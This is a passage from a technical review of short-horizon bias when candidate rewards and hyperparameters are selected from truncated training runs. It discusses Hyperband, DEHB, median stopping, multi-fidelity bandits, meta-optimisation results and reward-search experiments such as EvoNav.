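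This lets a slow starter survive, but only in the right bracket. Suppose each new candidate has a one-in-eight chance of being a slow starter like the one above and otherwise resembles the fast ones. The brackets that start at t = 12.5 and t = 25 will nearly always drop a slow starter, but the other two will keep it. Those two test eight candidates in total, so the chance that they include at least one slow starter is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%.

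A designer who used the same 12.25 full runs to train twelve candidates to the end would have an 80% chance of finding one. Hyperband therefore does worse in this example than no early stopping, because it uses 5.25 full runs on brackets that can hardly ever succeed. Awad and colleagues point out that Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search (full runs on randomly drawn candidates). It can be far faster where early rankings are reliable.

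Early scores were reliable in most of the experiments that Li and colleagues ran. When they tuned a small neural network on three sets of images, with a total budget of 50 full runs per search, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. Repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better than Hyperband on all three sets. On a different kind of classifier, the first bracket tested over 250 settings in about 20 minutes, while rival methods could test three in that time. Li and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have run only the most aggressive bracket on many of these tasks. An exception was a network for recognising handwritten digits, where the second most aggressive bracket did best over 70 trials and Hyperband came close.

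Li and colleagues conclude that aggressive early stopping is generally safe for neural networks. Their evidence comes from settings such as the learning rate in image classification, so the conclusion needs testing before it is applied to reward functions. While a bad learning rate is often obvious early in training, a reward function that leads to poor final performance may look excellent at that stage, because shaping can speed up early learning.

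Li and colleagues also describe an exception that fits rewards fairly well. The best value of some settings depends on the amount of training or data. For example, the maximum depth of a decision tree should grow with the data set. A small test is then a poor guide to a large one, and early stopping loses much of its benefit. They advise replacing such a setting with one that depends less on scale, such as the minimum number of data points in each leaf. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait rewards have the same dependence, since the best reward values for worms and fish changed with the agent's lifetime. It is hard to see how rescaling could remove it there, because the change reflected which behaviour the agent had time to learn.

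The benefit of early stopping also depends on the total compute budget. In a comparison of 13 optimisers, Eggensperger and colleagues found that methods using low-compute tests were much faster when compute was scarce, but less useful when it was plentiful. A designer with enough compute for many full runs has less reason to risk dropping the best candidate.

### What DEHB adds

Hyperband draws new candidates at random in every bracket, so it doesn't use the results of earlier brackets to choose them. DEHB, proposed by Awad and colleagues, replaces most of these random draws with differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. Each candidate has to be a list of numbers, so DEHB can search over the weights in a reward function but not directly over program code. Researchers have since used it to tune such weights.

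Differential evolution makes a new candidate in three steps. It takes three existing candidates and computes

v = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

where F is a scaling factor, 0.5 in Awad and colleagues' experiments. If the balance weight w is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in the three candidates, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4. The method then mixes v with an existing candidate, taking each number from one or the other at random. Finally it tests the mixture and keeps the better of the old and new candidates.

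DEHB keeps a separate population for each training length. The first bracket is ordinary successive halving on random candidates. In later rounds of the search, the best candidates at a short length form a pool of parents instead of simply moving up to the next length. DEHB builds new candidates from these parents and tests them at the longer length. A new candidate enters the population at that length only if it beats the one it would replace after the same amount of training.

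This last rule protects against misleading short tests. If a weight looks good at t = 12.5 but poor at t = 100, its descendants won't displace better candidates in the full-length population. Each bracket also begins with ordinary differential evolution within its own population, without parents from shorter runs. Awad and colleagues note that search at the full length can therefore continue even if the short tests are useless.

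DEHB protects slow starters less than Hyperband does in one respect. Hyperband's full-length bracket trains new random candidates to the end, and any of them might be a slow starter. DEHB draws candidates at random only once, for the shortest runs of the first bracket. It fills the populations for longer runs with candidates that did well in shorter ones, or with their descendants. If the first cut removes every slow starter, the search can recover one only by recombining the weights of fast learners. That is easy if a slow starter's weights are close to a fast learner's, or if the differences between candidates happen to point towards them. It may take very long if the slow starter depends on an unusual combination of weights.

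Awad and colleagues report that DEHB finds good settings on ordinary hyperparameter problems up to 1,000 times faster than random search and up to 32 times faster than BOHB, a strong method that combines Hyperband with a statistical model of which settings work. Short tests are often informative on these benchmarks, and the speed-ups don't measure how often DEHB recovers a candidate that a short test has wrongly rejected.

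### Median stopping

Another way to stop a run early is to compare it with completed runs instead of with other runs still in progress. *Google Vizier* (Moitra, Sculley and colleagues, 2017) describes a tuning service used at Google that includes a median stopping rule. For each completed run, the rule averages all the scores up to step s. It stops a new run at step s if its best score so far is below the median of those averages.

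The averaging makes the rule lenient, since each average includes the low scores from the start of training. Suppose several fast candidates have finished and the middle one has a plateau of 0.50. By t = 12.5 its average score so far is 0.215, although its current score is 0.36. The slow starter has reached 0.221, slightly above that average, and it stays above the average from then on, so the rule never stops it. But a check at t = 5 would have stopped the slow starter, whose score was 0.095 against an average of 0.107. To avoid this, the designer would have to wait until about t = 11 before the first check.

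Because median stopping is lenient, it saves less compute. Compared against the same completed runs, a fast candidate with a plateau of 0.40 would continue until t = 50, and one with a plateau of 0.47 would run to the end. The rule also can't stop anything until some runs have finished. In Google's tests on an image classifier and a language model, median stopping made random search two to three times faster and still found the best run every time. That speedup is smaller than Hyperband's best results, but the risk of dropping the best candidate seems lower.

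### Assuming a limit on the error

A designer could also decide how far to trust a short test before using it. *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) treats a short test as biased, not just noisier than the full test. Its example is a clickbait ad, which may get many clicks in its first hours but do poorly over a longer period. More short trials of the ad would only repeat the misleading result.

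The MF-UCB algorithm requires a known bound ζ (zeta) for each shorter test, which is the most that any option's average score on that test can differ from its average on the full test. For each option, it calculates an optimistic estimate at every test length by adding ζ and an allowance for noise to the average score, then uses the lowest of these estimates. At each step it picks the option with the highest estimate and runs the shortest test for which the noise is still large enough to make another run informative. Options whose estimates fall below the best known score receive few further tests.

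This protects a slow starter only if ζ is large enough to cover its later improvement. In the running example, the slow starter rises by 0.64 between t = 12.5 and t = 100, while the best fast reward rises by 0.17. A designer who has seen only fast candidates might set ζ = 0.17. The slow starter's optimistic estimate would then be 0.22 + 0.17 = 0.39, which is lower than the level every fast candidate reaches, and the algorithm would soon stop testing it. With the correct bound of 0.64, the slow starter's estimate is 0.86 and the algorithm keeps it. But every fast candidate's estimate is then above 0.9, so the short test can't eliminate any of them and saves no compute.

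At t = 50 the correct bound is much smaller. The slow starter has 0.23 left to gain, so ζ = 0.23 is enough. Once a full run has shown that the slow starter reaches 0.86, the best fast reward can be ruled out, because its optimistic estimate is only 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83. The short test has to run for half the length of a full run before it is useful in this way.

Kandasamy and colleagues also have a somewhat different goal from a reward designer, who cares only about the final choice. Their method tries to lose as little as possible over all its tests, counting each one by how good the tested option really is. For either goal, their central assumption requires one ζ to cover every candidate, so a single slow starter makes the bound loose for all the fast ones. Some other bandit methods assume instead that each option improves with training at a shrinking rate, which lets the bound differ from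 one candidate to the next.

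## Is this the short-horizon bias known from meta-optimisation?

The term "short-horizon bias" comes from research on meta-optimisation, which tunes the settings of a training process by the loss, or error, reached after a limited number of steps. A typical setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's weights. Choosing rewards from short runs is a similar problem, because in both cases a choice that gives a good early score can lead to a worse final one. But the causes differ, so the conditions that remove the bias in meta-optimisation don't prevent it in a reward search.

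### Steep and flat directions

The term comes from *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018), a paper on gradient-based meta-optimisation. In this method, a program trains a network for a fixed number of steps, calculates how a small change in the learning rate would affect the final loss, adjusts the rate and starts again. This can take thousands of training runs, so researchers used runs of perhaps a hundred steps and hoped that the resulting settings would also suit much longer training. Wu and colleagues found that such short runs lead to learning rates that are far too small.

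They explained the bias with a problem simple enough to analyse exactly, the noisy quadratic:

loss = ½ × Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the weights, and the curvature hᵢ sets how steeply the loss rises in that weight's direction. The minimum cᵢ moves randomly around a fixed point at each step. This imitates the noise in ordinary training, where each update uses only a small random sample of the data.

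A high learning rate makes good progress in flat directions, but in steep ones the weights keep chasing the noise. Lowering the rate calms the steep directions almost at once and slows progress in the flat ones. Suppose there are two directions, with h = 1 and h = 0.01, and the variance of the minimum is 1/h in each. Training at a rate of 0.5 has brought the loss in the steep direction down to 0.17, where the noise holds it, while the loss in the flat direction is still 1. (These figures leave out the part of the loss that no choice of weights can remove.)

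| Learning rate from now on | Steep, after 10 steps | Flat, after 10 steps | Total, after 10 steps | Total, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 for 90 steps, then 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.44 |

A ten-step test picks the low rate, which is the worst of the three options after 100 steps. The best option keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it at the end.

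Wu and colleagues tested a version with 1,000 directions, tuning both the learning rate and the momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next). A greedy schedule, which chose both settings at each step to minimise the loss one step later, ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell during those steps.

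The same thing happened with a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The learning rate followed the formula α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β, where t is the training step. Wu and colleagues had the program tune the starting rate α₀ and the decay exponent β over horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The 100-step horizon produced a β more than 100 times as large as the 20,000-step horizon did, so the rate decayed much faster. When they trained networks for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps ended with a training loss over 1,000 times as high as the one tuned over 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, but even the 1,000-step horizon gave a noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

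Adjusting the learning rate during training didn't avoid short-horizon bias. With a lookahead of five steps, the program quickly cut the rate to very small values, whatever rate it started from.

### Do the conditions for avoiding the bias carry over?

Wu and colleagues found that on the quadratic problem the bias disappears if there is no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and the same noise. In both cases, greedy choices are also the best long-run choices. If this carried over to reward search, a designer could make short tests free of the bias by removing the randomness from training.

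Even in meta-optimisation, the noise-free result holds only if the program can choose both the learning rate and the momentum afresh at every step. Its greedy choices then match the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss that any gradient-based method can reach in the same number of steps. With less freedom, the bias can return. An example is a comparison of two fixed learning rates, without momentum or noise, on the two directions from the table, with a starting loss of 1 in each. After five steps, the total loss is 0.90 at a rate of 1.0 and 1.17 at a rate of 1.9. After 50 steps, it is 0.37 and 0.15 respectively. The lower rate removes the error in the steep direction in one step, but the higher rate makes faster progress in the flat direction.

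Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found a similar reversal in language models when they varied the length of warm-up, the gradual rise of the learning rate to its peak at the start of training. When the peak was high, a longer warm-up could give a worse loss at first and a better one later, even when both runs were stable. They reproduced the reversal in a quadratic without noise. There, a high peak rate makes the weights overshoot in the steepest directions, so errors in those directions fade slowly. A longer warm-up spends more steps at lower rates, which remove those errors faster.

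A reward search can go wrong even without noise or uneven curvature. The crossing learning curves in the successive halving example came from smooth, deterministic formulas. The bias there arose because the rewards led to different plateaus, whereas a learning rate mostly affects how training approaches a fixed goal.

Data mixing, the choice of how much weight to give each source of training data, has the same feature as reward search. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyses an example with a single model parameter θ. The loss that matters is θ²/2, so the best value is θ = 0. One data source has this same loss, while the other has the loss (θ − 1)²/2 and pulls the model towards θ = 1. The first source is therefore the right one to train on.

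Suppose training starts at θ = −10 with a learning rate of 0.1. One step on the first source moves the model to −9. One step on the second moves it to −8.9, which is closer to 0, because the second source's target is further away and so produces a larger step. The second source stays ahead for 28 steps, after which the first leads permanently. With enough training, the first source brings the loss to 0, while the second levels off at 0.5. The second source therefore behaves like a reward that produces fast learning but levels off at low performance. A short test picks the wrong source even though the problem has no noise and only one direction, and so meets both conditions for greedy choices to be safe.

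Das and colleagues prove that a program that adjusts the mixture after every training step can end up giving the right source a weight near 0 instead of 1 if the model starts far enough from the optimum. A longer horizon fixes this, and the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

Wu and colleagues suggested that larger data samples, or optimisers that even out the curvature, might make short horizons safe for tuning learning rates. Those measures could reduce the part of a reward's early disadvantage that comes from noisy training, but they can't make up for a lower plateau. Potential-based shaping is closer to Wu and colleagues' setting because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, though an agent may still stop exploring before finding it.

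### What a reward designer can do differently

Gradient-based tuning can lower a learning rate to whatever value gives the best short-run score, whereas a designer who picks from a finite list can do no worse than the worst candidate on it. But this protection weakens as the search improves. Wu and colleagues observed that a poor meta-optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well, and warned against relying on this because a better meta-optimiser would give worse results. A larger reward search probably has the same weakness, since it has more chances to find a reward that suits only short runs.

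In the noisy quadratic, a short test can also reveal the better choice if the designer lowers the learning rate before measuring the loss. After ten steps in the table above, the high rate has made more progress in the flat direction, but noise in the steep direction hides it. If both runs then continue for ten steps at the low rate, the run that started at the high rate reaches a loss of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for the other. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger problem. When they added 50 steps with a falling learning rate before measuring the loss, the test favoured higher rates.

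This might help, but only if the agent trained on a reward has already learned a skill that leads to a high plateau and still acts too randomly to show it. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait environment, an agent that had never carried a worm to the fish had no fishing skill for a better test to reveal.

A reward designer can also undo a bad choice more easily. Each candidate has its own agent, so the designer can save a checkpoint (a copy of the agent's weights and training state) before dropping the candidate, and resume it later. The slow starter that successive halving dropped at 12.5% of a full run would have taken the lead after about another 33% if it had been resumed. A program that adjusts the learning rate during a single run has no second network to switch to that has been learning at the higher rate all along.

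Checkpoints are less useful in a search like Eureka's, where each round of candidates builds on the previous round's winner. If a short test rejects a slow-starting reward function in the first round, its checkpoint is still available, but later rounds still explore variations on a fast learner. The early scores then steer the whole search, much as a short-horizon gradient steers meta-optimisation.

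### How much a longer horizon helps

Using the full horizon would correct the bias, but it leaves less compute for trying other settings. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) measured both effects in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. They tuned the learning rate, the momentum and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The short-horizon methods adjusted these settings every ten steps during a single run. The full-horizon version completed a run, used all of it to adjust the settings and then restarted, repeating this 30 or 50 times.

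Clarke and colleagues first shortened the training problems to make full horizons feasible. On three small data sets where the network predicts a number, the full horizon clearly helped. Compared with exact gradients over a short horizon, it cut the average test error over 60 random starting settings from 30 to 14 on UCI Energy, from 100 to 49 on UCI Power and from 0.052 to 0.032 on Kin8nm. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the median test loss was 0.436 with the full horizon and 0.434 with the short one. They suspect that harder problems have many similar local optima, where tuning gets stuck whatever the horizon.

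The full-horizon version used 30 times as much compute on the small data sets, so its gains there can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone. In another test on Fashion-MNIST, Clarke and colleagues kept the compute constant and lengthened the horizon to 200 steps, which left room for fewer adjustments. The median loss rose slightly, from 0.385 to 0.399.

When training on UCI Energy returned to its original length of 4,000 steps, the full-horizon method did much worse than the short-horizon method. Its average test error was 5.2, compared with 0.93, even though it again used about 30 times as much compute. It adjusted the settings only 30 times, while the short-horizon method adjusted them 400 times. The short-horizon gradients were biased, but there were enough of them to reach better settings.

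Das and colleagues derive how this balance depends on N, the fixed total number of training steps. The best horizon grows in proportion to log N without noise and to √(N log N) with noise. Going from 10,000 steps to a million would therefore make the best horizon 1.5 times as long without noise and about 12 times as long with it. Their proofs assume that each data source's loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, so the model can't get stuck. An agent can get stuck if it stops exploring, so the exact rates may not hold for it.

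They also ran a small experiment in which the validation images were rotated digits, and one of three training sources contained rotated digits too. An intermediate horizon worked best, because very short horizons gave that source too little weight and very long ones allowed too few adjustments.

### Recent corrections

Some methods use long runs without completing one before every adjustment. They are common in work on learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that compute the weight updates for other networks. *Celo2* (2026) uses one such method, persistent evolution strategies. The method splits a long run into segments, makes small random changes to the optimiser and adjusts it after each segment, while the network being trained continues from where it was. It attributes each loss to all the random changes since the start of the run, not only to those in the current segment.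 This removes the bias from splitting the run, but the run itself still has to be long enough.

Even with this method, a learned optimiser can get too little practice on later steps. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out that starting every run from scratch uses much of the compute on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. They saved the network at its lowest loss in each run and started 80% of new runs from a saved state. This alone made training unstable, so they also had the optimiser imitate a standard one at first.

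With both changes, a simple learned optimiser trained an image classifier to 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 32.1%. Imitation accounts for part of such gains, as it helped substantially on its own in a separate test on a small language model. Adding checkpoints gave a further advantage that grew later in training. Huang and colleagues use checkpoints to correct a bias in meta-optimisation, and a reward designer could similarly use them to continue a run that starts slowly.

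Other work estimates the gradient more accurately without lengthening the training horizon. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) proves a smaller bound on the gradient's error than simple truncation gives for the same number of training steps. But even an exact gradient of the loss after ten steps would still favour whatever looks best at that point. Longer horizons are hard to use because they make the calculation larger and less stable. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a four-layer network and a ten-step horizon, which together behave like a 40-layer network.

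The right horizon also changes during a run as the remaining training decreases. *Planning to Learn* (2026) tests a training loss that accounts for the remaining training budget. On MNIST, only a horizon that shrank over the run consistently improved on the standard loss. On a larger image network, very short fixed horizons did substantially worse than the standard loss.

Topollai and Choromanska correct the bias by predicting how the best setting changes with the length of training. They fit a formula for the loss to three short runs with different warm-ups, then use it to choose a warm-up for a longer run. For targets of up to 128,000 steps, this worked better than keeping the warm-up that did best in the short runs. In a larger test at one of the higher peak learning rates, the formula was fitted to the first 50,000 steps and gave a warm-up of about 48,000 steps for a run of 250,000 and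 about 126,000 for a run of a million. After a million steps, the formula's warm-up gave a loss of 3.338, compared with 3.402 for a fixed warm-up of 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the common rule of warming up for 10% of the run, which gave 3.340.

The formula works because warm-up length is a single number with a smooth effect on the loss. A designer who varies only the weight w on the humanoid's balance term might find a similar pattern. But if a language model writes each reward function as a separate program, the candidates have no shared number to put into the formula, so the designer would have to extrapolate each candidate's learning curve individually.

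## What have experiments on reward search found?

Several searches that test candidate rewards on short runs have found rewards that beat hand-written ones. They give much less evidence on how often a short test rejects a better reward. To measure that, researchers would have to train an agent on every candidate for a full run, score each agent early and at the end, and compare the two rankings. None of the reward searches described below reports such a comparison. A study of a different training choice comes closer to doing so, and it found that successive halving missed the best option on one robot task.

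### EvoNav's three stages

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, searched for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowded space. The simulator puts up to 20 moving people in a square 12 metres wide, and the main measure is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal in time without a collision. A language model writes eight candidate rewards, starting from a simple hand-written one, and then revises them in three stages:

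| Stage | How it tests a candidate | Training per test | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranks recorded trajectories | none | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| 2 | Trains a small policy, then runs 50 episodes | 8,000 steps | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| 3 | Trains a full policy, then runs 500 episodes | 10 million steps | 8 × 3 = 24 |

The first stage uses 100 recorded scenes with ten robot trajectories in each. A fixed rule ranks the ten, with success above progress and progress above collision. The candidate reward produces a second ranking, by how much reward each trajectory has earned so far. The candidate's score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over all moments and scenes. When there are no ties, this is

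ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. If the candidate swaps the best two of the ten trajectories and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.99. The language model sees these scores and writes the next generation by altering candidates, combining them or starting afresh. One generation takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

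Like CARD's check on recorded attempts, this score doesn't show whether an agent can learn from the reward.

The second stage does train agents, using A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO) to train a fresh small policy on each candidate reward. The language model then uses the success rate, path length and other measures to find weaknesses in the reward, and edits its code to fix them. After 16 rounds, the third stage repeats the process for three rounds with full-size policies trained with PPO.

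Zhao and colleagues describe a run in the second stage as 8,000 gradient steps and one in the third as ten million environment steps. The second-stage run is 1,250 times shorter if both figures count the same kind of step, which they may not. The second stage also uses a different learning algorithm, a smaller network and shorter test episodes, so if the two stages ranked the candidates differently, nobody could tell from this design how much of the difference came from the shorter training.

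With the resulting rewards, the robot succeeded in 93.2% of episodes when the simulated people varied in size and speed and sometimes changed their goals. It succeeded in 91.4% with rewards from CARD, 86.7% with rewards from Eureka and 89.4% with the hand-written reward of an existing navigation system. The search took 9.2 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for CARD.

Most of the improvement came before any full training. Rewards from the first stage alone gave a success rate of 90.1%, and rewards from the first two gave 92.9%. The third stage added 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.6. It reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of episodes, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

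### Did EvoNav's short tests agree with its long ones?

EvoNav assumes that rewards ranking highly in tests that use little compute tend to stay strong with the full model, an assumption Zhao and colleagues call proxy consistency. They compare it to the scaling laws of language models, where small models trained for a short time help to predict how larger ones will do. They describe two ways to check it, the rank correlation between the rankings of successive stages and the top-k preservation rate, which is the share of the best k candidates at one stage that are still among the best k at the next.

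Zhao and colleagues give no value for either measure. They say only that a rank correlation above 0.5 would indicate effective guidance. Their evidence is a plot in which the scores from the second and third stages have nearly the same distribution, and they take this as confirmation that the short tests predict the long ones.

The score distributions in two stages can be similar even if the candidates change order. Suppose eight candidates score 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 0.93 in the second stage, then get the same scores in reverse order in the third. The two distributions are identical, but the rank correlation is −1 and choosing by the short test gives the worst reward.

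A short test could miss the best reward even if its rank correlation were above 0.5. Suppose the best of eight candidates comes sixth in the short test, and the other seven stay in the right order. The best candidate has moved five places and five others have each moved one, so Σd² = 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ = 1 − 180/504 = 0.64. Three of the four best candidates are still in the top four, a preservation rate of 75%, but a designer who kept only the top four would drop the best reward.

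With so few candidates, chance can also affect the rank correlation. Two random orders of eight items have a rank correlation of 0.5 or more about one time in ten. To test proxy consistency properly, a study would need many more candidates or many repeated searches, and it would have to report the selection loss as well as the correlation.

A preservation rate would also have an unusual meaning in EvoNav, because the later stages drop no candidates. According to the paper's text, only a small subset reaches full training, but in the pseudocode all eight candidates pass from each stage to the next. Candidates are eliminated mainly in the first stage, where each generation replaces the previous one.

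The language model could then edit a good reward into a worse one. A reward that produces slow learning at first would score badly after 8,000 steps, so the model would edit it. After sixteen rounds, the edited reward could produce faster learning but lower final performance, all before the first full run. Comparing the rankings from the second and third stages wouldn't reveal this, because the original version would appear in neither. Zhao and colleagues could measure the loss by giving a full run to every version of each reward, including those that the model replaced.

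### Tuning reward weights with short runs

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues searched over numbers instead of code, tuning the weights in an existing reward function together with the learning algorithm's settings. The tasks included landing a probe quickly (LunarLander), making a simulated robot walk as far as possible (Ant and Humanoid) and cleaning a table with a robot arm (Wipe). The reward functions had between three weights (Ant and Humanoid) and seven (Wipe).

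Dierkes and colleagues used DEHB, which generates new candidates from the best ones in shorter runs. They chose it because Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu had found in 2023 that it did better than other tuning methods in reinforcement learning. The shortest runs in that earlier work were one hundredth of a full run. Dierkes and colleagues were more cautious. They used three training lengths, each three times the previous one, so the shortest was one ninth of a full run. For Humanoid, this is about 580,000 of 5.2 million steps.

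The length of the shortest run matters a great deal for a slow starter. In the model from the section on successive halving, the fast reward scores 0.06 after one hundredth of a full run and the slow starter scores 0.02, a gap that ordinary noise between runs would hide. After one ninth the scores are 0.40 and 0.20, and after one third they are 0.58 and 0.49. Such a slow starter would therefore be behind at both shorter lengths that Dierkes and colleagues used and lead only in the full run.

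Each candidate's score was an average over three seeds. A whole search used as much training as 133 full runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC (soft actor-critic, another widely used algorithm). Dierkes and colleagues repeated every search five times and trained ten new agents on each winner. These are the median results for three of the tasks, with the default values as a baseline:

| What the search tuned | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SAC | Wipe, SAC | LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) |
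|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 | 101 | 273 |
| Reward weights only | 4,464 | 5,284 | 108 | 287 |
| Algorithm settings only | 4,826 | 4,881 | 132 | 265 |
| Settings, with random reward weights | 5,112 | 5,913 | 134 | 262 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 | 136 | 234 |

Tuning both the reward and the algorithm's settings worked best in all four columns, though it didn't help in every case. On Ant with PPO, for example, tuning only the algorithm's settings gave 8,111 and tuning both gave 8,049. The larger search was hardly slower. In most cases with SAC, it caught up with the better of the two narrower searches after about a third of its budget.

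These results show that a search with short runs can find good reward weights. They don't show what the search loses by using short runs, because every DEHB search used the same three training lengths. The comparisons varied what the search tuned and how it proposed new values. Dierkes and colleagues would have needed another search with the same total compute and only full runs to isolate the effect of the short ones.

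Short-horizon bias might explain one of the results. On LunarLander with PPO, searching over reward weights alone led to a slower landing than the default weights did (287 compared with 273), although the search range included the defaults. The search also did worse than the defaults on Ant with PPO, by a smaller margin (6,706 compared with 6,785, where higher is better). The short runs may have eliminated weights that would have done better with longer training. But the search may also have tried too few candidates, or chosen weights that happened to do well on its three seeds. With SAC on LunarLander, the same kind of search improved the landing time from 208 to 175.

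In the row with random reward weights, DEHB still tuned the algorithm's settings, but the weights were drawn afresh at random at each step. On Humanoid with SAC, this reached 5,913, close to the 6,033 from tuning both settings and weights. Either good weights are fairly common in the search range, or early scores did little to help the search choose which weights to try next, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

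Dierkes and colleagues also mapped how reward weights and settings interact. For PPO on LunarLander, they paired 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of a setting such as the learning rate, and averaged ten runs for each pair. The best weight for approaching the landing pad changed a lot with the settings, while the weight on tilting hardly mattered. In a joint search, each short run tests a reward and its settings together. A good reward can fail the first cut only because it was paired with a learning rate too low to show progress in one ninth of a run, and the search may count this against the reward. The cuts also favour both rewards and settings that learn fast.

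### Equal budgets and warm starts

Claims about saved compute are hard to compare across papers because each search has its own tasks, learning algorithm and number of candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes many of these differences by using a shared framework and equal budgets, but this requires changing the methods. Eureka, REvolve and R\* test 8 candidates per round instead of their published 16, and RDA tests 8 instead of 4. RF-Agent runs for 5 rounds instead of 11. All methods use the same learning algorithm on each benchmark, so a method that worked better with its original algorithm may lose some of its advantage.

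CARD trains one candidate per round and used about a tenth as many environment steps as the other methods, which had equal budgets. It scored worse, though by less than the difference in compute would suggest. CARD saved compute by testing fewer candidates, so this result is not direct evidence about shorter runs.

Even when every candidate reward gets the same number of training steps, the resulting policies can differ in total training. RDA uses a warm start, so each new candidate's policy begins as a copy of the best policy found so far. The other published methods in the comparison train every policy from scratch. After five rounds of a million steps each, a policy from RDA may have had five million steps of training, under five different rewards, while a policy from Eureka always has had one million.

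Warm starts also change what a short run measures. A candidate in round five may score well because it inherited a skilled policy, even though the same reward might teach a new agent very little, so scores from different rounds are poor evidence about which reward is better. A warm start could either help or hurt a reward that new agents learn from slowly. In the Fish-or-Bait environment, a reward for fish would score well at once if the inherited agent already knew how to carry bait, but an agent that had learned to eat worms would first have to unlearn that habit.

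*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, switching on one at a time, and warm starting was not among the four that clearly helped. ROSKA, another method in the framework, starts each policy from a blend of the previous best policy and random weights, and uses short training runs to choose the proportions. Those runs are truncated evaluations too, so they may favour blends that improve performance early in training.

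The same study contains a small test of stopping runs early. While looking for a better search method, its researchers tried a version that could end a run early, based on how well the agent was doing on its own candidate reward. They compared task success on four difficult robot-arm tasks with that of RDA:

| Version | Steps per search | Difference from RDA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 10.7 million | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.23 |
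| Gentler early stopping | 19.4 million | −0.01 | −0.14 to +0.09 |
| No early stopping | 24.8 million | 0.00 | −0.12 to +0.16 |

Early stopping saved more than half the steps with no sign of harm. It probably didn't improve the rewards, since the intervals overlap and each version ran only three to five times per task. The final recipe, ERA-U, switched early stopping off and scored highest, at +0.21. But it also trained 40 policies per search instead of 24 to 30 and changed how the policy to score was picked, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer runs.

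This kind of early stopping is also milder than successive halving. It depends only on the agent's progress on its own reward, so a candidate doesn't have to keep up with faster ones. A slow starter could continue as long as its agent kept improving, but it might still be stopped if its curve stayed flat for a while before rising.

An earlier search, by Alet and colleagues in 2020, also stopped weak candidates early. It looked for programs that generate curiosity rewards, which encourage an agent to explore. The best programs also worked outside the environment in which the search found them, on tasks such as landing a probe and making a simulated ant walk. This doesn't show whether the search had stopped a better program, and finding out would require finishing the runs it cut short.

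### A neighbouring test: training emphasis instead of rewards

*Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward fixed, and its candidates are different ways of training on that reward. The test is still useful here because the results of successive halving can be compared with full runs of the candidates.

The policies produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Training corrects errors at every noise level, from almost pure noise to an almost finished action. The "timesteps" in the title are these noise levels, not steps of reinforcement learning. A single number, α, sets how much weight each level gets in training, with lower values putting more emphasis on high noise. The best α depended on the task. Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a jointed arm, did better with more emphasis on high noise than the standard weighting gives. Spot,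 a four-legged robot, did best with the standard weighting or a slight shift towards low noise.

Ma and colleagues applied ordinary successive halving to a set of values for α. It took about half the compute of running every candidate in full. For example, halving four candidates, starting at a quarter of a full run, takes the compute of 2 full runs instead of 4. In most tasks, the selected candidate matched or beat the standard profile. On Spot, halving did not select the best profile.

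Halving usually beat the standard profile, which shows that the search was worth doing. Finding the best candidate is harder, and that is the relevant standard for selection loss. A search can beat the standard profile and still fall short of the best candidate on every task. One miss among a handful of tasks is also too little data to estimate how often halving fails.

The study suggests that halving worked because a task's preferred profile stays fairly stable during training. Some of its other results suggest otherwise. On three image tasks and two robot tasks, a schedule that changed α during training reached a higher peak than the best fixed value tried. In one of the image tasks, where the reward asked for pictures resembling a handwritten 7, a profile that did poorly when used from the start became useful after an earlier phase with a different one, which no short test of that profile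 alone could have shown.

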